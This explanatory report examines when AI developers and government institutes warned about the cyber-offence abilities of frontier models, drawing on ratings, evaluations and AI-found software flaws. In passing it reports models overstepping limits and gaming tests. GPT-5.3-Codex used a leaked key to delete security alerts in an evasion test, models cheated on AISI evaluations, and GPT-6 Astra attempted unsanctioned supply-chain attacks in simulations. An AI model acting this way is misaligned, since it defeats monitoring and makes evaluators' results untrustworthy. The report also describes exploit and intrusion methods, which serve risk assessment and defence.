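GPT-5.3-Codex also exploited mistakes in the test environment. In a scenario about evading detection, it set off too many alerts to finish the task, then found a key in a log that gave it access to the system collecting the alerts. It deleted the alerts and retrieved the flag. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed the scenario, though it kept trying similar methods. In another scenario, HTTPS Oracle, the model recovered a password from logging traffic instead of finding the intended weakness, but it solved the scenario properly after OpenAI fixed that mistake. Real networks contain such mistakes, so these attempts are evidence of useful skill even where OpenAI did not count them as passes.

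The three scenarios it failed were the one that required evading detection, Leaked Token, and an attack that required forging a trusted certificate and redirecting network traffic. OpenAI had fixed an unintended flaw in Leaked Token since December, so the failure does not show that the new model was worse at it than GPT-5.2-Codex. The new model did best on undefended networks. Its failure to evade detection matters more for the High rating, because one way to meet the threshold is to automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets.

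Irregular's results are weaker evidence for changing the rating. GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks, but about the same on evasion and slightly lower on finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI had not treated as High, equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories.

Even the gain on network attacks is uncertain, because Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own programming tool, with web search, and the two older models in a different set-up. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 68% on network attacks in that February comparison, but it had scored 79% in December, when Irregular used another set-up and only medium and hard challenges. GPT-5.3-Codex's lead over GPT-5.2-Codex is 18 points using the February score and seven points using the December score.

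CyScenarioBench, made by Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. The model has to choose between branches, respect restrictions and recover when the target is not in the expected state. Neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor GPT-5.2-Codex solved any of the challenges. A model can qualify for a High rating either by reliably automating whole operations against hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The result is evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do the first, because a model that could should have solved at least some of the challenges. It is weaker evidence about the second, which does not require running a long campaign.

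In tests, GPT-5.3-Codex could exploit straightforward flaws in web applications about nine times in ten, and could sometimes complete multi-step attacks on small simulated networks with few defences. It had not been shown to automate operations against hardened targets, and the outside tests suggested that it could not yet do so dependably. OpenAI still had a good case for precaution, because its tests could show that a model had an ability but not that it lacked one, scores had risen quickly over the previous year, and waiting for proof would have meant releasing the model without the stricter safeguards.

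The date is a less useful sign of when the ability arrived. GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had rated below High only 49 days earlier, was close to its successor on most of the measures. If someone had used GPT-5.2-Codex in January to automate the exploitation of important flaws, the December rating would formally count as a miss, but only because of a few points on one test.

The rating also gave defenders no time to prepare, because OpenAI published it when it launched the model. Logged-in users could use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, though OpenAI monitored their use and required frequent users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. Only the forecasts of 18 November and 10 December, which came 79 and 57 days before the launch, gave maintainers time to act before attackers had the model.

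OpenAI aimed these safeguards mainly at sustained campaigns that could cause systemic harm. It distinguishes such campaigns from "conventional cyber abuse", which includes phishing, stealing passwords, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. A rating below High in 2025 therefore did not rule out that a model could help with ordinary cybercrime.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI next changed its rating six months later, when it made a precautionary announcement about Astra on 7 August 2026. It had reached its conclusion the night before, based on test results and expert assessments. It had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

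The February and August ratings were both precautionary, but only the August one gave outsiders some time to prepare before they, or attackers, could use the model. In February, OpenAI announced the rating and released the model together. In August, it published its conclusion within about a day, while Astra was still unreleased. That warning still came too late to help with anything Astra had already done inside OpenAI, and the public release date is the wrong starting point for judging that risk.

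OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in November 2026. It had already announced that Astra met the threshold, so the public mainly learned from the new rating that a second model did too.

### Google's alerts

In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first Gemini model to reach Google's cyber alert threshold. Google had already made the model public. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that it was available without a model card, Google's document summarising a model's abilities and safety tests. A Google spokesperson had said a week earlier that the card was "forthcoming".

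Google published the first edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. In it, Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". The edition that Google updated on 9 May contains the alert, along with new results for a later version of the model. The best available estimate is therefore that Google gave the warning between 16 April and 9 May, after the first version of the model came out.

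Google used two sets of tests. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 easy capture-the-flag tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google considered these tasks relevant to full automation but not to uplift (help for a human attacker), because a model that failed them might still speed up other parts of an attack.

The second set was new, and Google built it to measure that help. An outside company supplied challenges in four skills: gathering information about a target, developing hacking tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only four of the 12 hard challenges, which were at the level of an experienced security professional. Google concluded that the model was below both of its cyber critical capability levels, but the overall results were strong enough to cross the alert threshold for cyber uplift level 1. Google thought revisions "in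 the next few months" could produce a model that reached the critical level.

Google's warning was earlier and more specific than what OpenAI published at the time. It named the capability and gave a rough timeframe, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. But Google said only that a model could reach the level, so the forecast would not be wrong even if none did.

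On 1 August 2025, Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends more computation on each problem. In November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think as the models that had originally reached the cyber alert threshold. It rated Gemini 3 Pro the same way, over the alert threshold but below the critical level.

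Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google had reported four for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, and better tools, more attempts or a different version may explain the increase. Google allowed between ten and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut on two challenges, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them as intended.

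In May, Google justified its rating by noting that the model failed most of the hard challenges, which it called representative of real-world scenarios. By November, Google relied instead on preliminary results from 13 new challenges, each simulating a full attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of them from beginning to end.

Google had good reasons to use harder tests. It had expected the old challenges to become too easy and had commissioned the new ones from the same company, and a full attack is closer to a real intrusion. But a zero on the new challenges does not show how far the model got. A model that completed four stages of a five-stage attack would score zero, even though it could save a great deal of work for a human attacker able to do the fifth. Google had made a similar point in May, when it said that poor results on its autonomous tasks could not rule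 out uplift.

To help interpret its test results, Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. It divided each attack into seven phases and asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. These estimates are a more direct way to assess help for attackers than counting completed challenges, but Google did not publish them in the report, so readers cannot check how close Gemini 3 Pro was to the critical level. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but had difficulty with hard ones.

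Google had also changed the threshold. The May model card used the older wording, with its factor of ten, while the November report used the current wording, which is based on severe harm. Google DeepMind had issued version 3 of its framework between the two, on 22 September, and said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest measures (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google did not say whether Gemini 3 Pro met the older threshold, so the November rating cannot show whether Google's spring 2025 forecast was right.

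In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the new model had greater cyber ability than Gemini 3 Pro but gave it the same rating. Google had run additional tests because earlier models had crossed the alert threshold. The model card gives no cyber scores, but it says the model's Deep Think mode performed considerably worse once Google accounted for the extra computation.

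An alert threshold gives a signal only the first time a model reaches it. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the number of hard challenges solved rose from 4 to 11 out of 12, but Google's rating did not change. Someone who followed only the ratings would have learned nothing new between spring 2025 and February 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the same month that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI treated its model as High, while Google placed its own below the critical level. Google DeepMind reports that, with the same supporting software, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of programming tasks done through a computer's command line. The test measures programming rather than hacking, and Google's threshold concerns more severe harm than parts of OpenAI's do. Still, the comparison suggests that the developers' rules may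 explain the different ratings as well as the models' abilities do.

Google could also have issued a precautionary rating. Its framework has a category for models that "cannot rule out being at" a critical level, and Google initially put Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in this category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Further analysis showed the model was below that level. For cyber, Google judged the evidence good enough to rule out the critical level for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

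Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google first gave access only to trusted cyber defenders because of the model's advanced cyber abilities, and planned a wider release. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach to the model's safety on 13 October, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared the same month. The restriction was a clear public sign of concern, but it is not equivalent to a rating, since a company may restrict a model that is below its critical level. Unlike the 2025 alert, the restriction gave defenders access to the model before the general public.

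### Anthropic's statements

Anthropic reported in its May 2025 Claude 4 system card that Claude Opus 4 had solved 22 of 39 tasks from Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag tasks, and two of four network challenges. It concluded that the Claude 4 models had not shown "catastrophically risky capabilities" in cyber.

That verdict ruled out only the ability to cause catastrophic harm, so it would still hold if an intruder used Claude to steal data from a few companies.

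Anthropic took a more urgent tone within two months. *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), which it published on 15 July, describes models as "advancing toward human-level cyber offense capabilities in some scenarios". Anthropic had tested the same models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with Pattern Labs (later renamed Irregular). The tests ranged from single capture-the-flag challenges to complex simulated networks. Opus 4 was markedly better at changing its approach when something failed than earlier models, which tended to repeat the same mistake.

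The May and July statements about the same models are consistent, because a model can approach human skill in some scenarios without being catastrophically dangerous. But someone who read only the May statement could reasonably have thought there was little to prepare for. The July statement comes closer to a warning, although it gives no timeframe and does not specify which scenarios an attacker could expect the model to handle.

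In autumn 2025, Anthropic said that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity. This was stronger than either earlier statement because it concerned what models could already do in practice. But Anthropic cited misuse it had already seen, as well as tests, so the statement counts as a warning only of later attacks. Anthropic's last warning before the incidents it cited was the one in July, unless they began earlier, in which case it may have given none.

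In 2026, Anthropic faced the question of who should have access to its Mythos models. The Indian Express compares its position with Google's over Argon, and reports that the rollout led to a dispute with the US government amid fears that foreign military and intelligence agencies could misuse the models. As with Argon, a decision about access is evidence of how seriously people took a model's abilities, but it does not show when the model was rated.

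### Dates and types of warning

The date of the first warning depends heavily on how closely the rated model must match the one used in the event. If a statement about any developer's model counts, Google's alert came 272 to 295 days before OpenAI first treated a model as High. If the warning must concern the same model, Google's alert covers only Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an attack with GPT-5.3-Codex had no earlier rating of that model. The table includes ratings below a threshold because they can turn a late warning into a miss.

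| Date | Developer and model | Public statement | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | Below High | Rating below threshold |
| 16 April to 9 May 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over the alert threshold; a model could reach the critical level within months | Alert and forecast |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | No "catastrophically risky capabilities" | Negative finding, no formal threshold |
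| 15 July 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Models approaching human-level offence in some scenarios | General assessment |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Below High | Rating below threshold |
| 1 August to November 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Over the alert threshold, below the critical level | Alert |
| Autumn 2025 | Anthropic, AI models in general | "Inflection point" reached | General assessment, partly based on misuse |
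| 18 November 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High; High expected "in the near future" | Rating below threshold, forecast without deadline |
| November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Over the alert threshold, below the critical level | Continued alert |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI, upcoming models | Likely to reach High | Forecast without deadline |
| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High; forecast repeated | Rating below threshold, forecast without deadline |
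| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | Precautionary rating |
| February 2026 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Over the alert threshold, below the critical level | Continued alert |
| By 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | High, below Critical | Rating |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical not ruled out | Precautionary rating |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical | Confirmed rating |
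| 30 September 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | First access limited to trusted cyber defenders | Access restriction |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Rating |

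## What government institutes reported, and when

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers, sometimes before release, and publishes scores and trends. As far as its reports show, it has never defined how much hacking ability makes a model dangerous, so it issues no ratings like OpenAI's High and Critical. AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025. The UK government stated in a press release that day, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the findings were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks.

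An analyst therefore cannot date a warning from AISI by a change of rating. The best substitute is the date AISI first published a statement that a model had a particular ability. Readers can also use a published trend as a forecast, but they have to decide what level of ability would be dangerous and work out when the trend will reach it.

### How fast the time horizon was growing

The December report estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling roughly every eight months. It also found that success on apprentice-level tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert-level task. A security manager could have learned from these figures that models were improving quickly from a low base, but not what kind of organisation they could break into.

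AISI made the eight-month estimate in November. In February 2026 it estimated internally that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI made the new figure public in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), which appeared on 13 May, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

For between 74 and 101 days, AISI had the faster estimate while the public had only the slower one. A horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year if it doubles every eight months (2^(12/8)), and about 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months (2^(12/4.7)). Anyone who planned a year ahead from the published figure was therefore expecting less than half the growth implied by AISI's faster estimate.

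A provisional figure published in February would probably have held up. AISI found that leaving out any single model moved the pre-Mythos doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, implied a similar 4.2 months. There were still reasons to hold the estimate back. It was based on a small number of models, the November estimate had been based on even fewer, and an institute that published every internal revision might lose readers' trust. Officials may have known the figure before 13 May, since AISI tracks the trend to help governments prepare, but a hospital or a software maintainer could act on it only from that date.

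By that day, even the 4.7-month estimate was probably too slow. Two models tested since February, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both that trend and the eight-month one. AISI did not know whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### What the estimate rests on

AISI calculates the horizon from its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks in skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and attacking web applications. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date.

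AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, so the cap limits how long it can work. AISI does this to keep old and new models comparable, and because without the cap the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Attackers have no such limit. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI test, the median run of one OpenAI model used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6.

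The cap may also make the trend understate how fast ability is growing. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so the cap limits them more than it limited earlier models. AISI later reported on its blog that raising the cap changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve.

Other errors can push scores upwards. On 21 July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found the same problem with the Cybench capture-the-flag tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task by finding the answer online in three instances. Looking things up is useful to an attacker too, but an attacker would not find a published solution for breaking into a particular company.

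The suite had also become too easy. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Under the cap, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Because the models failed so rarely on the longest tasks, AISI could not set a useful upper limit on either model's horizon.

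Six tasks are also very few. If they were a random sample of all the hacking tasks that take a person eight hours or more, a model that solved all six might still solve only 61% of such tasks (0.05^(1/6), at 95% confidence), below the 80% that the horizon requires. So in May 2026, a reader could learn that the newest models were well ahead of the trend, but not how far ahead. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that the same difficulty existed across the field, and that developers and researchers were looking for replacements for tests built around isolated tasks.

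### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's tests on cyber ranges were a more concrete warning. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from studying the target to taking full control, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the cap in the narrow suite, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

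AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone had gained access to the network. This is the earliest statement about Mythos in which AISI named a kind of victim, so it is a good one to date a warning from. AISI published it between 7 April, when Anthropic announced the model, and 20 April, when a later post appeared on AISI's blog.

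The conclusion was narrow because the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The test also left out getting into the network, which can be the hardest part of an intrusion.

The doubling time would have been a bad guide to when models would gain this ability. A 20-hour attack is 75 times as long as the 16-minute tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do reliably, a gap of a little over six doublings. Those would take about 50 months at eight months each, or about 29 months at 4.7 months each. Mythos Preview finished the attack within seven months of Sonnet 4.5's release. The trend was not necessarily wrong, because the two measurements used different tasks, budgets and success rates (three in ten for the attack, 80% for the tasks). But an attacker who can try several times does not need an 80% success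 rate, and someone who used the trend to decide how long they had to prepare would have been wrong by about two years or more.

A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three successes for the earlier version. It also became the first model to solve "Cooling Tower", a range based on industrial control systems, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The higher score on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself that the newer version is more capable. If the two versions were equally able, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The first solution of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, though the earlier version had got stuck on that range's ordinary office computers, not its industrial equipment.

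The Decoder reports that Anthropic had also given this newer version to its partners. The partners were therefore using a model that had the same name as the one in AISI's April report but was probably more capable. An analyst who matches warnings to events by model needs to check the version as well as the name.

GPT-5.5 also solved The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. Meserole (2026), in testimony published by the Frontier Model Forum, dates AISI's evaluation of the model to 30 April. So within about three weeks of the first report, readers knew that two companies had models with this ability.

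### What the American institute published

CAISI is part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In late 2024, under its earlier name, it joined AISI in publishing pre-release tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its main public cyber results in 2026 came from reports that evaluated Chinese open-weight models against American ones. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that CAISI agreed in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements are not test findings, so they cannot count as warnings.

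On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the most capable models overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap in hacking. GLM-5.2, which anyone could download from 16 June, had similar cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. The test gives the model the patch for each flaw, so it measures the ability to exploit known flaws rather than find new ones.

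The cover of the GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, but the text cites the developer's market value as of 17 July. This version must therefore have appeared at least 31 days after the release. Attackers could already have downloaded the model by either date.

The timing was better for Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to let people download it by 27 July. AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on 23 July. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them, as AISI had concluded about Mythos Preview in April.

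| Results published | Model | Completed The Last Ones | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 16 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | – | 11 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Kimi K3 was further behind Mythos Preview than its single success suggests. Its average of 17 steps was almost the same as that of Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. It also failed to exploit any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench to run an attacker's own code, while the most capable models succeeded with 20 on average. GLM-5.2 reached only step 11, although CAISI's combined score had placed it level with Opus 4.6. A model that matches another on separate skills may therefore still be worse at a long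 attack.

The July assessment told defenders that developers could no longer keep this ability from attackers by restricting access. It came 94 to 107 days after AISI's April report, its first on Mythos Preview. That gap is a fair estimate of the notice the April report gave of a downloadable model that could occasionally do the same thing.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's forecasts

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on cyber defence. It bases its forecasts on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and published research as well as technical tests, so they only partly meet the definition of a warning based on evaluation. But unlike AISI's trend, they specify types of attacker and give dates by which the predictions should come true.

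In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast that AI would almost certainly make attacks more numerous and more damaging over the next two years. NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with deceiving people and studying targets. It expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help with moving between machines inside a network, and to give novices none. The forecast period ended in January 2026, less than three months before AISI reported that a model had moved through an entire simulated network.

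NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed on 7 May 2025. It identified AI help with finding and exploiting flaws as the most significant development to come. Attackers were already exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days, and NCSC said AI would almost certainly shorten that time. The report gave system owners good reason to patch faster, almost a year before the Mythos results.

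In the same assessment, NCSC judged that advanced attacks automated from beginning to end were "unlikely to 2027", and that skilled people would still have to take part. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%, so one such attack would not prove the judgement unreasonable. It is unclear whether "to 2027" includes that year. Still, a busy reader would probably have concluded from the judgement that preparing for attacks without a human operator could wait, although NCSC added that technical surprise was likely.

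NCSC's forecasts in late 2026 were more urgent. In its annual report of 3 November, NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-powered malware would be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026) adds that NCSC expected repeated AI-powered attacks on infrastructure within two years. But NCSC also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, so the November report is a warning only of later attacks.

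### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built harder ranges with advice from NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its designers left no route open on purpose. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had solved it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

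The models had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows computers. They received only that objective, and had to get past protections such as encrypted internal traffic and security software on each machine. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. An infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short.

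A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI had intended by letting the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they still had no login details. According to Help Net Security, the range also had no human or AI team responding to the intrusion, one of the Windows protections against password theft was off, and the software lacked the latest patches. The models ran without their cyber safeguards. But AISI thinks they might do better with better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance.

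The experiment is strong evidence that the Astra models can find their own way through a well-secured network once inside. It is much weaker evidence that they could break in from the internet or evade a good security team. It also provides a rare outside check on OpenAI's ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, failed throughout, while GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical, succeeded throughout. The difference in ratings therefore reflected a real difference in ability, but because the range had no defenders, the experiment cannot confirm that Astra met the Critical threshold as worded.

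AISI published this check 91 days after OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. A gap in AISI's testing may partly explain the delay. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident in its own tests, which it disclosed in August, and could not resume most of its work until around 1 October. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, reports on whether the model would attempt attacks that nobody had asked for. All the actions were simulated, so the results could not show how well the model would perform against a hardened network.

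NCSC used the Zero Energy result to warn ordinary organisations in a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In it, deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports him saying that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, and he expected downloadable models with similar ability during 2027. He also advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which would include NCSC's own forecast of May 2025.

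## Comparing ratings with vulnerabilities found by AI

AI systems found a new flaw in widely used software in August 2024, about eight months before Google announced that one of its models had crossed the company's cyber alert threshold. By April 2026, a single model had found thousands of such flaws. Most of the people behind these discoveries were researchers who reported the flaws so maintainers could fix them.

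The discoveries count as events because the models were searching real software with no planted flaws. But a discovery is weak evidence that a model has reached a capability threshold if an expert told the model where to look and then picked out the one real finding from dozens of false ones. Most of the early discoveries also did not include a working exploit.

### Two flaws in SQLite

The August 2024 discovery came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that automatically find and repair software flaws. DARPA, the US Department of Defense research agency that ran the competition, reported that systems in the semifinal found 22 flaws that the organisers had planted and one real bug in SQLite, a popular database engine (DARPA, 2024). The bug was a null-pointer dereference, a mistake that usually only crashes the program.

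The bug inspired researchers at Google to look for a more serious flaw in SQLite. They used Big Sleep, an agent that Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, had built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google Project Zero (2024) described what Big Sleep found in a post public by 1 November, when Willison (2024) linked to it.

The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones, and asked the agent to look for related unfixed problems. The agent could browse the code and run the program in a debugger. In the successful run, its first test failed because a module was missing. It found a substitute and eventually wrote a one-line database query that crashed the program. SQLite used −1 as a special column number, and one function did not handle it, so the program could write to memory outside the space it had reserved.

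Google's researchers thought the flaw was probably exploitable but did not describe an exploit, and they gave no count of runs or false reports. They reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Fuzzing, an existing method that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, failed to find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. The researchers still thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

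Google's cyber alert, which concerned a later model, came 166 to 189 days after 1 November. The closest thing to an earlier warning was a Project Zero post reporting that Big Sleep's predecessor had beaten the previous best results on a set of cyber tests made by Meta. The higher scores were a sign of progress, but a software maintainer could hardly have concluded from them that AI would soon find new flaws in SQLite.

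### The Linux kernel flaw found with o3

OpenAI's o3 allows a much closer comparison, because the same model was rated and used to find a flaw. OpenAI rated o3 below High in April 2025. Security researcher Sean Heelan used o3 to find a new flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) described the flaw on 22 May, about five weeks after the rating.

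Heelan had already found another ksmbd flaw by hand and was using it to test the model. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code and a short explanation of the software, and told it to look for use-after-free flaws, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released. He ran the test 100 times. By his count, o3 found the known flaw in eight runs, reported no flaw in 66, and produced 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, so at least one count is slightly off.)

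Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7 on this test, but the difference between eight successes and three could easily be due to chance. The evidence that o3 was better than Sonnet 3.5 is much stronger.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw only once, but in the other reports he found a flaw he had not known about. Two connections can share one ksmbd session, and if a user logs off through one of them, the kernel frees that user's record while the other connection may still be using it. An attacker might exploit this to corrupt the kernel's memory. Heelan used only the model, without tools or agent software, and estimated about 50 false reports for every true one.

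If o3 had a 1% chance of spotting the new flaw in each run, 100 independent runs would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding it at least once. Heelan's search used about ten million input tokens (roughly 100,000 per run), which many attackers could afford.

The discovery does not show that OpenAI rated o3 too low, because it fell far short of the automated discovery and exploitation that would have put the model at High. Heelan chose the software and the type of flaw to look for, and he had the expertise to recognise a correct report among many wrong ones. He did not describe a working exploit. One flaw found this way is also weak evidence that a model could remove a bottleneck for attackers working at scale.

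o3 was arguably closer to automated discovery than this account suggests. Heelan selected the code by a rule that a program could follow, and he told a reader that a model can produce 99% nonsense and still be useful if its answers can be checked. Software that tested each report automatically could have replaced much of his reading. But the same reader objected that the new flaw closely resembled the one Heelan was using as a test. Both involve the same user record, so the case is poor evidence that o3 could find other kinds of flaw. Even a fully automatic search would have met only half of OpenAI's criterion, because nobody had shown that o3 could exploit what it found.

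o3's discovery of a kernel flaw is better classified as an event without a warning about the same model. A kernel maintainer who knew only that o3 was below High would have had no particular reason to expect it to find such a flaw within weeks. Heelan thought o3 could make expert researchers significantly more efficient, but OpenAI's High threshold is based on automation, so a model can help an expert a great deal and still be below it.

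Google's alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 13 to 36 days before Heelan's post, so it could be an advance warning if a statement about another developer's model counts. Heelan does not say which day he found the flaw, so the alert may have come after he found it.

### Repeated attempts and automatic searches

Results on CyberGym, a test based on real open-source projects, can depend heavily on the number of attempts. The test has models reproduce known flaws from short descriptions and look for flaws that nobody has reported. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (3 October 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in 5% of projects with one attempt and in over 33% with thirty. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had found them in about 2%.

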